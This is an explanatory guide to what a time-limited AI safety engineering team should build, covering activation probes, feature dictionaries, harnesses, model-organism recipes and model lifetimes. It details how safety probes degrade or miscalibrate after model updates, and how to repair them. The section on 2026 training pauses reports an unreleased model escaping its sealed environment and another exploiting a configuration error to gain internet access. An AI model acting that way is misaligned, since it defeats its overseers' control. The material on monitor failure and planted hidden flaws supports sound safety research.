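# Choosing what a fixed-term AI safety engineering team should build: model-specific outputs and transferable methods

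## What a safety team can deliver, and what each output depends on

AI safety engineering is the building of tools that detect, measure or limit harmful behavior in AI systems. Much of it now concerns large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Some teams doing this work have a fixed end date. Focused research organizations, for example, are non-profits that exist for a limited term to build one scientific tool, dataset or method. A team with about two years must choose its deliverable before anyone has built the models people will be using when it disbands. Developers replace their models within months, so a tool fitted closely to a current model may not work well until that model is out of use.

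The team can accept that risk and build a *model-specific output*, which depends on the internals of particular models, or it can build a *transferable output*, which is designed for use on models that nobody has trained yet. Most deliverables contain some of each.

### The things a team can build

Take a team that wants to catch people asking a model for help with breaking into computers.

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is one saved version of those weights. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download, is a checkpoint. Training it for another hour on any data produces a different one.

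A model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called *activations*. If each vector has 4,096 entries, a ten-token prompt produces ten such vectors at every layer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to detect some property from the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind computes

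$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$ at one chosen layer, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ is a vector that the probe learns. If $s$ passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or looks at it more closely. The appeal is the price, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

To find $w$, the team needs prompts that someone has labeled harmful or harmless. It runs each prompt through the model and stores the resulting vectors with the prompt's label. These stored pairs are called *labeled activations*. One example is the vectors for "How do I get into my neighbor's router?" stored with the label "harmful".

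A *feature dictionary* is meant to break activations down into many thousands of recognizable components, rather than detect a single property. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network in two halves. The first half turns an activation into a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, and the second half rebuilds the original activation from that vector. Training reduces the rebuilding error. Each position in the long vector is a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes, for example, a feature that responds to percent signs that mark proportions or rates.

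The remaining outputs are separate from the model. A *harness* is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools, runs it safely, and records and scores the result. One example is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on Inspect and uses its three parts: a task (the data), a solver (the system that attempts the task) and a scorer. For the break-in team, a harness might start a sealed-off computer, give the model a command line and log what it types.

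A *task specification* gives the instructions, environment and scoring rule for one test, precisely enough for a stranger to run it. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, the agent submits one overall figure and four component figures. It earns 0.60 if the overall figure is within 5 points of a locked reference value, and another 0.10 for each component figure within 0.10 of its own reference value. Anyone running the test would therefore give 0.90 to an agent with the overall figure and three component figures within range.

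Finally, a *protocol* is a written procedure for measuring or validating something, independent of any one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) gives one for probes. The tester trains a probe on a model, freezes the probe, updates the model, runs the same held-out prompts through the updated version, and scores the new activations with the old probe. Duan set the failure criteria before the full run.

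### How to read a detector's score

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless prompts scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The 9 and the 7 are higher than all four harmless scores, and the 4 is higher than all but the 6. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

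AUROC can mislead because it depends only on the order of the scores, while a working detector also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the probe catches two of the three harmful prompts with no false alarms. If an update to the model then raises every score by 4, AUROC is still 0.92 because the order hasn't changed, but the harmless prompts now score 10, 7, 6 and 5, and half of them reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same problem in public models. In their worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

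### Four questions to ask of any output

Whether an output remains useful after the current model is replaced depends on what must stay the same for it to work. Four questions cover most of these dependencies.

1. *Weights.* Does it need the exact weights of one checkpoint?
2. *Interface.* Does it need a particular architecture, tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) or programming interface (the commands through which other software calls the model)?
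3. *Ability.* Does it assume that models are about as capable as they are now?
4. *Technique.* Does it assume that people will still want the technique it serves?

A probe's weights are the first part to fail when the model is updated. Each entry of $w$ corresponds to one entry of the activation vector, and further training changes what those entries represent but leaves $w$ the same. The information usually survives. Duan found that a probe retrained on the updated model recovers most of the lost accuracy. None of the updates that Shire and Kim list changed the number of layers or the length of the vectors, so an old probe can keep returning a number for every prompt without an error, and someone has to check whether the number still means anything. Engineers at Google met the general problem well before today's language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley,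 Holt and colleagues called it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle and warned that even improving one learned component can damage the systems that use its output.

A harness depends little on a model's weights, and an incompatible interface is the first thing that stops it working. The clinical security test accessed Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's own message and tool-use interface, so someone has to write an adapter to run it on another company's model. An adapter cannot fix every incompatibility. For example, prefilling is a technique for questioning a model that forces it to begin its answer with words the tester chose. If a provider does not allow prefilling, a tool that relies on it will not work on that provider's models, even if the rest of the harness does.

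Protocols can also have an interface dependency. Duan defines an update as a change that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer interface, so layer 12 of the old model corresponds to layer 12 of the updated one. That covers a fine-tuned version (one with some further training), but the correspondence fails for a new generation with a different number of layers. A team would have to extend the procedure before applying it to such a model.

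Task sets fail first when the tasks are too easy or too hard for those being tested. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden flaws, such as a secret political loyalty, and measured how often an AI investigator could find each one with different tools. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator found one of the flaws, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, so a better tool or investigator could add at most four successes. A precise scoring rule doesn't help when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails.

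Any of these outputs can fail because the technique behind it doesn't work well enough. In the AuditBench experiments, feature dictionaries helped the investigator little overall, and the three best tools all worked by prompting and sampling text. On one group of models, a dictionary did raise detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools found the same bias in 14 or 15. So a team could finish a sound dictionary for a model still in wide use and find that auditors prefer something else. Protocols can fail in this way too. Duan's failure criteria are based on AUROC, and when Shire and Kim applied them to their 18 comparisons, no probe counted as stale, not even the one whose false alarms had risen fifteenfold. A team that had planned to judge its work by those criteria alone would have had to revise them within the year.

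### Cases that are hard to classify

A classifier that reads only prompts and answers, never activations, does not depend on the weights of the model it guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built filters at Anthropic from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used them in one system that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and another that guarded Claude Opus 4. They did not think the difference between the guarded models affected their comparison much. The filter therefore looks transferable as far as weights are concerned.

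But the filter is itself a checkpoint and becomes outdated like any other. For a later version, the same team trained a new filter from Claude Haiku 4.5, and this change and the accompanying optimizations cut the running cost by a factor of three. The team reused the training pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic generates the training examples from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. This document can also be reused when the model changes, though it needs revision when the threats change.

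The plain-English labels written for dictionary features transfer worse than almost any other output covered here. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. In a smaller pair, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest available match in the other responded to characters embedded inside longer words. A label therefore applies to one numbered feature in one dictionary, and even a retrained dictionary for the same checkpoint needs most of its labels rewritten.

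The loss may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which reappear across training runs carry most of the useful signal, and that the others have little effect individually. A dictionary can also remain usable after its checkpoint changes. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a dictionary made for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including its labels, to their own fine-tuned versions of that model. It did not help much, but the experiment cannot show whether the mismatch was the reason. The procedure for writing a label and testing it against examples does carry over cleanly.

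A team can deliver a model with a planted flaw, along with the recipe that made it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. It is a model-specific checkpoint, but it doesn't go stale the way a probe does, because nobody updates it. It therefore serves as a fixed target for testing auditing tools. It can still lose relevance once auditors stop believing that they can learn much about current systems from a flawed Llama 3.3.

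The recipe is more durable. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the methods and datasets they had used on Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen 3 14B, a model from a different developer, and the planted flaws took hold there too. A recipe's weak point is its technique. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 released models, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car. The original recipe trained the models to imitate example answers. This installed the rules, but it also cut the models' score on a test of general chat to 85.7% of the unmodified model's, and a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked fell to 46.7%.

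Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with a newer method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and both measures recovered significantly. One of the interpretability tools also tended to reveal the rule more easily in models that regained more general ability, so tests on the original models may have understated how well the tool works. These results weakened the case for using the released models and the old training method, but the plain descriptions of the 80 rules remained just as useful.

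The split between model-specific and transferable outputs is clearest for a probe and its training code. The learned vector $w$ and the labeled activations are specific to one checkpoint, but a team can reuse the labeled prompts and the code that runs them through a model, collects the activations and fits a new $w$. Sheshadri and colleagues worked this way with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. They used the same pairs of contrasting prompts throughout and computed a new vector for each target model. The code still depends heavily on the model's interface, because it needs access to activations, which a company that sells its model only as a text service does not provide.

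Even probes vary in how much they depend on a model's weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe an input by its similarity to a set of anchor examples instead of by its raw vector. After small rounds of safety training on one model, these probes lost about a point of accuracy or less on average. A single project also often produces both model-specific and transferable outputs. The AuditBench team released its flawed models, the training data, the pipeline that produced them, the investigator and the evaluation framework. The models are fixed checkpoints, but the pipeline has already worked on a second model family. A proposal that promises "a probe" or "an auditing benchmark" therefore leaves out most of what its reader needs to know, namely which of these parts the team will document, test and hand over,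 and which will remain unreleased when the funding ends.

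## Estimate how long the target model will matter

A model-specific output is useful only while someone still cares about its model, and how long that lasts depends on the user. A tester who works only on the most capable systems may move on within weeks, while an academic may study the same model for years. A planner can choose between four clocks. All of them start on the day of the model's release, and each stops at a different event:

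1. a more capable model appears;
2. the developer stops using the model as a main product;
3. the developer withdraws it from its API (its programming interface for outside software);
4. researchers stop studying it.

### Time at the frontier

The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

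The seven-week figure probably overstates turnover for a team that builds probes, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. For example, GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power per answer. The two scores differ by 0.48 points, while the uncertainty range around GPT-5's score is about nine points wide. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

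Even so, a team that needs three months to build something for the current leading model should expect a different model to be ahead by the time the work is done.

### Time as a main product

For a company that monitors its own service, the model matters as long as customers use it there. The dates can be spread out, as with GPT-5.5.

| Event | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 0 |
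| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 is due to leave ChatGPT | 14 October 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 is still in the API, with no shutdown date | 18 November 2026 | 209 |

The model stopped being OpenAI's first choice well before it was due to leave ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated record of changes to its API, the company recommended GPT-5.5 to business customers on 24 June and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August. By 7 October it was recommending the GPT-6 family.

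GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for a similar length of time. *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, a summary by the consultancy Gend for its customers, gives 13 February 2026 as the date GPT-5 was retired from ChatGPT, 190 days after its release. Six months is therefore a reasonable first guess for how long an OpenAI model stays in ChatGPT.

Companies that build on someone else's model decide for themselves when to stop offering it. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September 2026, 208 days after Anthropic released it. Anthropic had promised to keep the model in its own API until at least February 2027. A team building a monitor for Copilot would need to base its estimate on GitHub's date.

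### Count the releases and project them

A planner can project how often top models will be replaced by counting one developer's past flagships. The next table lists the models that OpenAI released for general use as new top models, excluding cheaper, coding-only and Pro versions. Most dates come from the changelog, and the last comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

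| Flagship | Release | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | |

The eight gaps add up to 580 days, so the average is 72.5 days. Over a two-year program of 730 days, that pace gives

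$$\frac{730}{72.5} \approx 10$$

new flagships from this one developer. A team that takes six months to finish a probe would usually see two more flagships in that time.

The projection depends on which releases count as flagships. Adding GPT-4.1 and the research preview of GPT-4.5, both from early 2025, raises it to nearly 12. Counting only new whole-number versions lowers it to about two, because GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5. The larger counts are safer for planning a probe, since even a minor release can have different weights, and outsiders can't tell from a version number how much of the old model is left.

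Anthropic's pace is similar. It released six versions of Opus between 24 November 2025 and 22 September 2026, 42 to 73 days apart. New versions can also be cheaper, which gives customers a reason to switch quickly. Rojas reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

### Time until withdrawal from the API

Outside testers can keep using a model through its API after it has left the main product. Going by the two companies' dates, API access lasts about 12 to 21 months for models released in 2025.

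| Model | Release | API shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

Developers give some warning before they retire a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a date for each current model before which the company does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and it gave exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cloud providers that run Claude themselves set their own schedules.

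OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. But according to its own list, it gave notice on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. A cautious planner would therefore assume three months' notice. GPT-5.5 had no listed shutdown date as of 18 November 2026, so with three months' notice it would stay in the API until at least mid-February 2027, about 300 days after its release. With six months' notice, it would stay until at least mid-May.

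Shutdowns also affect models that a team has fine-tuned through a developer's service. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI has already closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs there either. A team that used this platform to plant a flaw in a model could lose the flawed model and be unable to make another one there.

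Probes and feature dictionaries need activations, so how long the model stays available through the API matters to an outside team building either one only if the developer has agreed to run the tool internally.

### Time in research use

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw the copies that researchers already have, so these models matter until researchers lose interest in them, which can take years. Studies in 2026 still used Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which Google and Alibaba released in 2024. Also in 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench on Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024.

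Researchers keep using old open models even though developers replace them quickly. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai followed its open-weight model GLM-4.6 with four newer versions at intervals of 51 to 83 days, about as short as OpenAI's. Older models are still useful for research because other people have already published tools for them and results that researchers can compare with their own.

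A simple way to estimate how long researchers will stay interested in a candidate model is to count the papers from the past three months that use it, then repeat the count before the main build starts. If the number is falling steeply, two more years of interest is a poor assumption.

Closed models can occasionally have a long research life too. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it has not committed to doing this for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It has also pledged to preserve the weights of its retired models, which keeps later study possible, but outside researchers can't benefit from those weights until Anthropic lets someone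 run them. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away researchers' access for "ongoing and comparative studies".

### Whether the 2026 pauses slowed turnover

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in the second half of 2026. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped the sealed environment where OpenAI was running it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The second came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

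Releases did not visibly slow down. GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap spanning the August pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days later, after the September pause. The average gap over the whole series is 72.5 days. OpenAI also released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, two days before training resumed. Anthropic's newest line sped up slightly over the same months. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version 69 days later.

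This is only weak evidence that pauses have no effect, because eight gaps are too few to detect a delay of a week or two. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 versions of its Sol and Terra models but no GPT-6.1 Astra before GPT-6.2 replaced the line, so the year's safety problems may have prevented one flagship release. A pause can also delay models that are months from release, in which case the effect would appear in 2027.

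If pauses took 60 days out of a two-year program, the projection would fall only from ten flagships to about nine. Pauses would have to be much longer to keep the target model from being replaced during a six-month build.

### Calculate the useful life

Let *L* be the time from a model's release until it stops mattering to a particular user, and *b* the time from the same release until the output is ready. The useful life is

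$$U = \max(0,\; L - b)$$

The maximum is there because an output that arrives too late has a useful life of zero.

Both times start at the model's release, so *b* includes any delay before the team begins. If a team chooses a year-old model, *b* is at least 365 days.

Suppose a team starts work on a probe for an open-weight model 60 days after the model's release. The team needs 150 days to label prompts, collect activations, and train and test the probe, so *b* is 210 days. The probe has two possible users. One is the model's developer, which runs the model in its own chat product and will replace it after 180 days, close to the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The other is an academic who expects to study the model for two years.

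| Probe ready after | Useful life for the developer (*L* = 180) | Useful life for the academic (*L* = 730) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 640 days |
| 210 days | 0 days | 520 days |
| 548 days (18 months) | 0 days | 182 days |

If the same probe is ready after 210 days, it is too late to help the developer, but the academic can still use it for well over a year. Finishing 120 days sooner would make it useful to the developer but give the academic only 23% more time with it. A team proposing work for product monitoring therefore has to show that it can build quickly, while a team proposing work for academic use mainly has to show that people will keep studying the model.

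A developer's own staff have the weights before the public does, so they can start early and may have a probe ready on release day, when *b* is zero. An outside team can match that only if the developer gives it early access.

*L* is a guess, and using only its average can mislead. Suppose *b* is 210 days and the developer is equally likely to replace the model after 150 days or after 250. The average *L* is 200 days, which gives a useful life of zero. But if the model lasts 250 days, the probe is useful for 40 of them, so the expected useful life is 20 days. It is better to calculate *U* for a short, a medium and a long *L*, and ask whether the project would still be worth funding if the short estimate proved correct.

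### Changes during a model's life

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In OpenAI's API, the name chat-latest refers to the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and changed the version behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so anyone who used it throughout called five versions in about five months. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one version.

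Bug fixes can also affect a probe. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they encoded images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Such a fix can change a model's activations on images even if most of its weights stay the same. Other updates are harmless to a probe. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it said the weights had not changed.

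People who run open models change them too. They fine-tune them on new examples or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behavior and leaves the original weights in place. They also compress models, for example by storing each weight with less precision so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes can alter the activations that a probe reads.

For a probe, *L* can therefore end at an update, before the model is retired. The changes to chat-latest came 23 to 62 days apart, so a product updated at that pace could change within weeks of its probe being ready. Unless the user can stay on one fixed version, the planner should assume that any update may end the probe's useful life until someone has tested the probe on the new version.

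## Test whether a trained probe survives a model update

Testing an old probe on an updated model takes little work if the team has saved the probe, its layer, its threshold, any scaling of its inputs, and a set of labeled prompts not used to train it. The team should also save the old model's activations on a few thousand varied prompts, because one of the repairs described below compares the old and updated models' activations on the same text.

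### The procedure

The first four steps follow Duan's protocol, and the fifth looks for the cause of a failure.

1. Freeze the probe and its threshold.
2. Write down which results will count as failure.
3. Run the held-out prompts through the updated model, using the same layer and token position as before.
4. Score the new activations with the old probe, and compare the results with the old model's.
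5. If the probe fails, train a fresh one on the updated model's activations and test that too. A good result means the model still carries the signal in a different form. A bad one suggests that a probe of this kind can no longer find it.

The comparison in step 4 needs three numbers. The first is AUROC. The second is recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. To measure it, the tester sets the threshold separately for each version of the model so that the probe flags 1% of the harmless prompts, then calculates the share of harmful prompts it flags. The third is the false-positive rate at the threshold already in use, because that rate determines how many harmless requests the product will block the day after the update.

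Measuring the last two numbers accurately takes many harmless prompts. With 150 prompts, a 1% rate allows only one false alarm, and a second would double the measured rate. With 1,000, if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%.

Duan's criteria are a starting point for step 2. A probe has a "big drop" if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, and is unusable if its AUROC ends below 0.70. Probes that scored below 0.75 on the original model are excluded because they were already weak. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one in three out of ten pairs, so a team guarding a product would probably want a stricter limit. The team also needs a limit on false alarms. Shire and Kim count a threshold as failed when its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. By that standard, 11 of the 18 comparisons that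 had passed Duan's criteria failed, ten with too many false alarms and one with too few.

### How often updates break probes

Duan's benchmark is the broadest test of this kind so far. It uses two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and probes for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan trained probes at six layers, five times each on different subsets of the training data, and tested them after each of twelve types of update. That would make 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three kinds of compressed checkpoint were not publicly available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

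Five of the updates are forms of quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. The other seven involve LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter. For six of them, Duan trained adapters for following instructions, for safety and for removing personal data, and tested each one both attached separately and merged into the model's weights. The seventh, QLoRA, is a safety adapter trained on an already quantized model.

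| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Drop of 0.05 or more | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

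The rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning, for any big-drop limit between 0.03 and 0.07.

The property matters almost as much as the update.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Drop of 0.05 or more | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
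| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates understate the danger of fine-tuning because they average over all twelve updates, and a third of the cells are quantization, which is nearly harmless. Quantization caused only 16 big drops in the whole benchmark. Even if all 16 were in personal-data probes, fine-tuning would still have caused big drops in 344 of those probes' 420 fine-tuning cells, or 82%. The personal-data probes also started closest to the 0.70 limit, which helps explain why so many ended up below it.

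Recall fell further than AUROC. For harmful requests, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples. Recall at that rate is still the better guide to what the user loses, because a probe that blocks requests has to work at a low false-positive rate.

The 2,520 cells are also not all independent tests. The five probes in each group differ only in which 85% of the training prompts was used to train them, and merging an adapter made almost no difference to which probes failed. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but 43% is not a precise forecast for another model.

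### The signal usually moves rather than disappears

Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 cells. The signal had therefore mostly moved from the old $w$ to a different direction in the activations.

That also suggests why quantization does so little damage. Quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs unchanged, which seems to keep the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and nothing in it protects the directions a probe uses. This explanation fits the results, but Duan did not trace which directions moved.

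The reason probes for some properties degrade more than others is less clear. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal data differently, which may have changed what the personal-data probes measure. But safety training left the refusal probes mostly intact, so changing a behavior doesn't necessarily break its probe. Duan also suggests that personal data is a narrow property that depends on a few concrete details in the text, and that fine-tuning may displace such properties more easily than broad ones like harmfulness.

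### Repair the probe without new labels

If the activations have moved in a regular way, a team can use label-free realignment to work out the movement and undo it.

1. Collect varied prompts, with no labels, that are not in the test set.
2. Run each one through both versions of the model and store the two activations as a pair, $x_i$ from the old version and $x_i'$ from the new one.
3. Find the matrix $A$ that best turns the new activations back into the old ones:

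$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A x_i' - x_i \rVert^2$$

4. For each new prompt, multiply its activation by $A$ and give the result to the old probe.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the old probe uses $w = (1, 0)$, so its score is the first entry. The update swaps the two entries and doubles the one that is now first. The team doesn't know this. It has two unlabeled prompts, one whose activation went from (4, 1) to (2, 4) and another that went from (1, 3) to (6, 1). Only one matrix reverses both changes:

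$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next table applies it to four test prompts.

| Prompt | Old activation | New activation | Old probe on new activation | Old probe after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 2) | (4, 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Harmful 2 | (4, 2) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 4) | (8, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| Harmless 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

On the old model, the probe ranks both harmful prompts above both harmless ones, for an AUROC of 1.0. On the new model, a harmless prompt gets the highest score and AUROC falls to 0.5. Mapping the activations before applying the probe restores the original scores exactly.

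The map adds no computation each time a linear probe runs, because $w \cdot (Ax') = (A^{\top}w) \cdot x'$. The team can compute $A^{\top}w$ once and use it as the new probe. In this example, the new probe is (0, 1), which reads the second entry instead of the first.

Real activations have thousands of entries, and the fit is never exact. A map between vectors of 4,096 entries contains nearly 17 million numbers, so a team with only a few thousand pairs has to restrict $A$ to get a sensible answer. Two common choices are a ridge map, which penalizes large entries in $A$, and a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections.

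Duan tried the method on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the probe back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the activations no longer matched, the map made the probes much worse, so the gains came from matching the two versions.

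The probe should still be checked after realignment, despite the perfect record on 111 cells. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B in which realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes left the probe worse than if it had not been repaired.

A team that still has its labeled prompts can also retrain the probe by running the prompts through the updated model once and doing a quick fit. Realignment is more useful to someone who received a finished probe without its training data, or who runs many probes on one layer, since a single map works for all of them. But it also requires the old model's activations, so the team cannot build the pairs if the developer has withdrawn the old model and nobody stored its activations.

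### Reset the threshold afterward

Realignment restores the ranking of prompts, but the old threshold may still be wrong. After Shire and Kim realigned their probes with a ridge map, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they checked. With a Procrustes map, it was off by that much in 13 of 27.

The team can restore the probe's false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the threshold that flags the target share of them, such as 1%. In the first nine comparisons that Shire and Kim ran, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble what users send now. The team still needs labeled harmful examples to measure recall, the share of harmful prompts the probe catches, at the new threshold.

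The same harmless prompts can also show that a probe's false-positive rate has changed. Shire and Kim compared two automatic checks on probes at many layers. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores flagged 91.8% of them, and correctly passed 89.8% of the cases without such a change.

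### Decide which probes to check first

A company with dozens of probes and frequent updates may not be able to retest them all at once. Duan therefore trained a model to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before testing the updated version: the kind of update, the property the probe detects, its layer, its earlier accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

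Duan tested whether the predictor could rank probes by their losses under conditions missing from its training data. When a whole family of updates was held out, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. When there was time to recheck 30% of the probes, using the predictor to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did.

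The predictor did less well on a model it had not been trained on, scoring 0.67 against 0.64 for the table. Duan had only two models, so the predictor could be trained on only one and tested on the other. Most of its accuracy came from basic facts about the probe and the update. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.67 with those facts alone and 0.70 with all the other measurements added.

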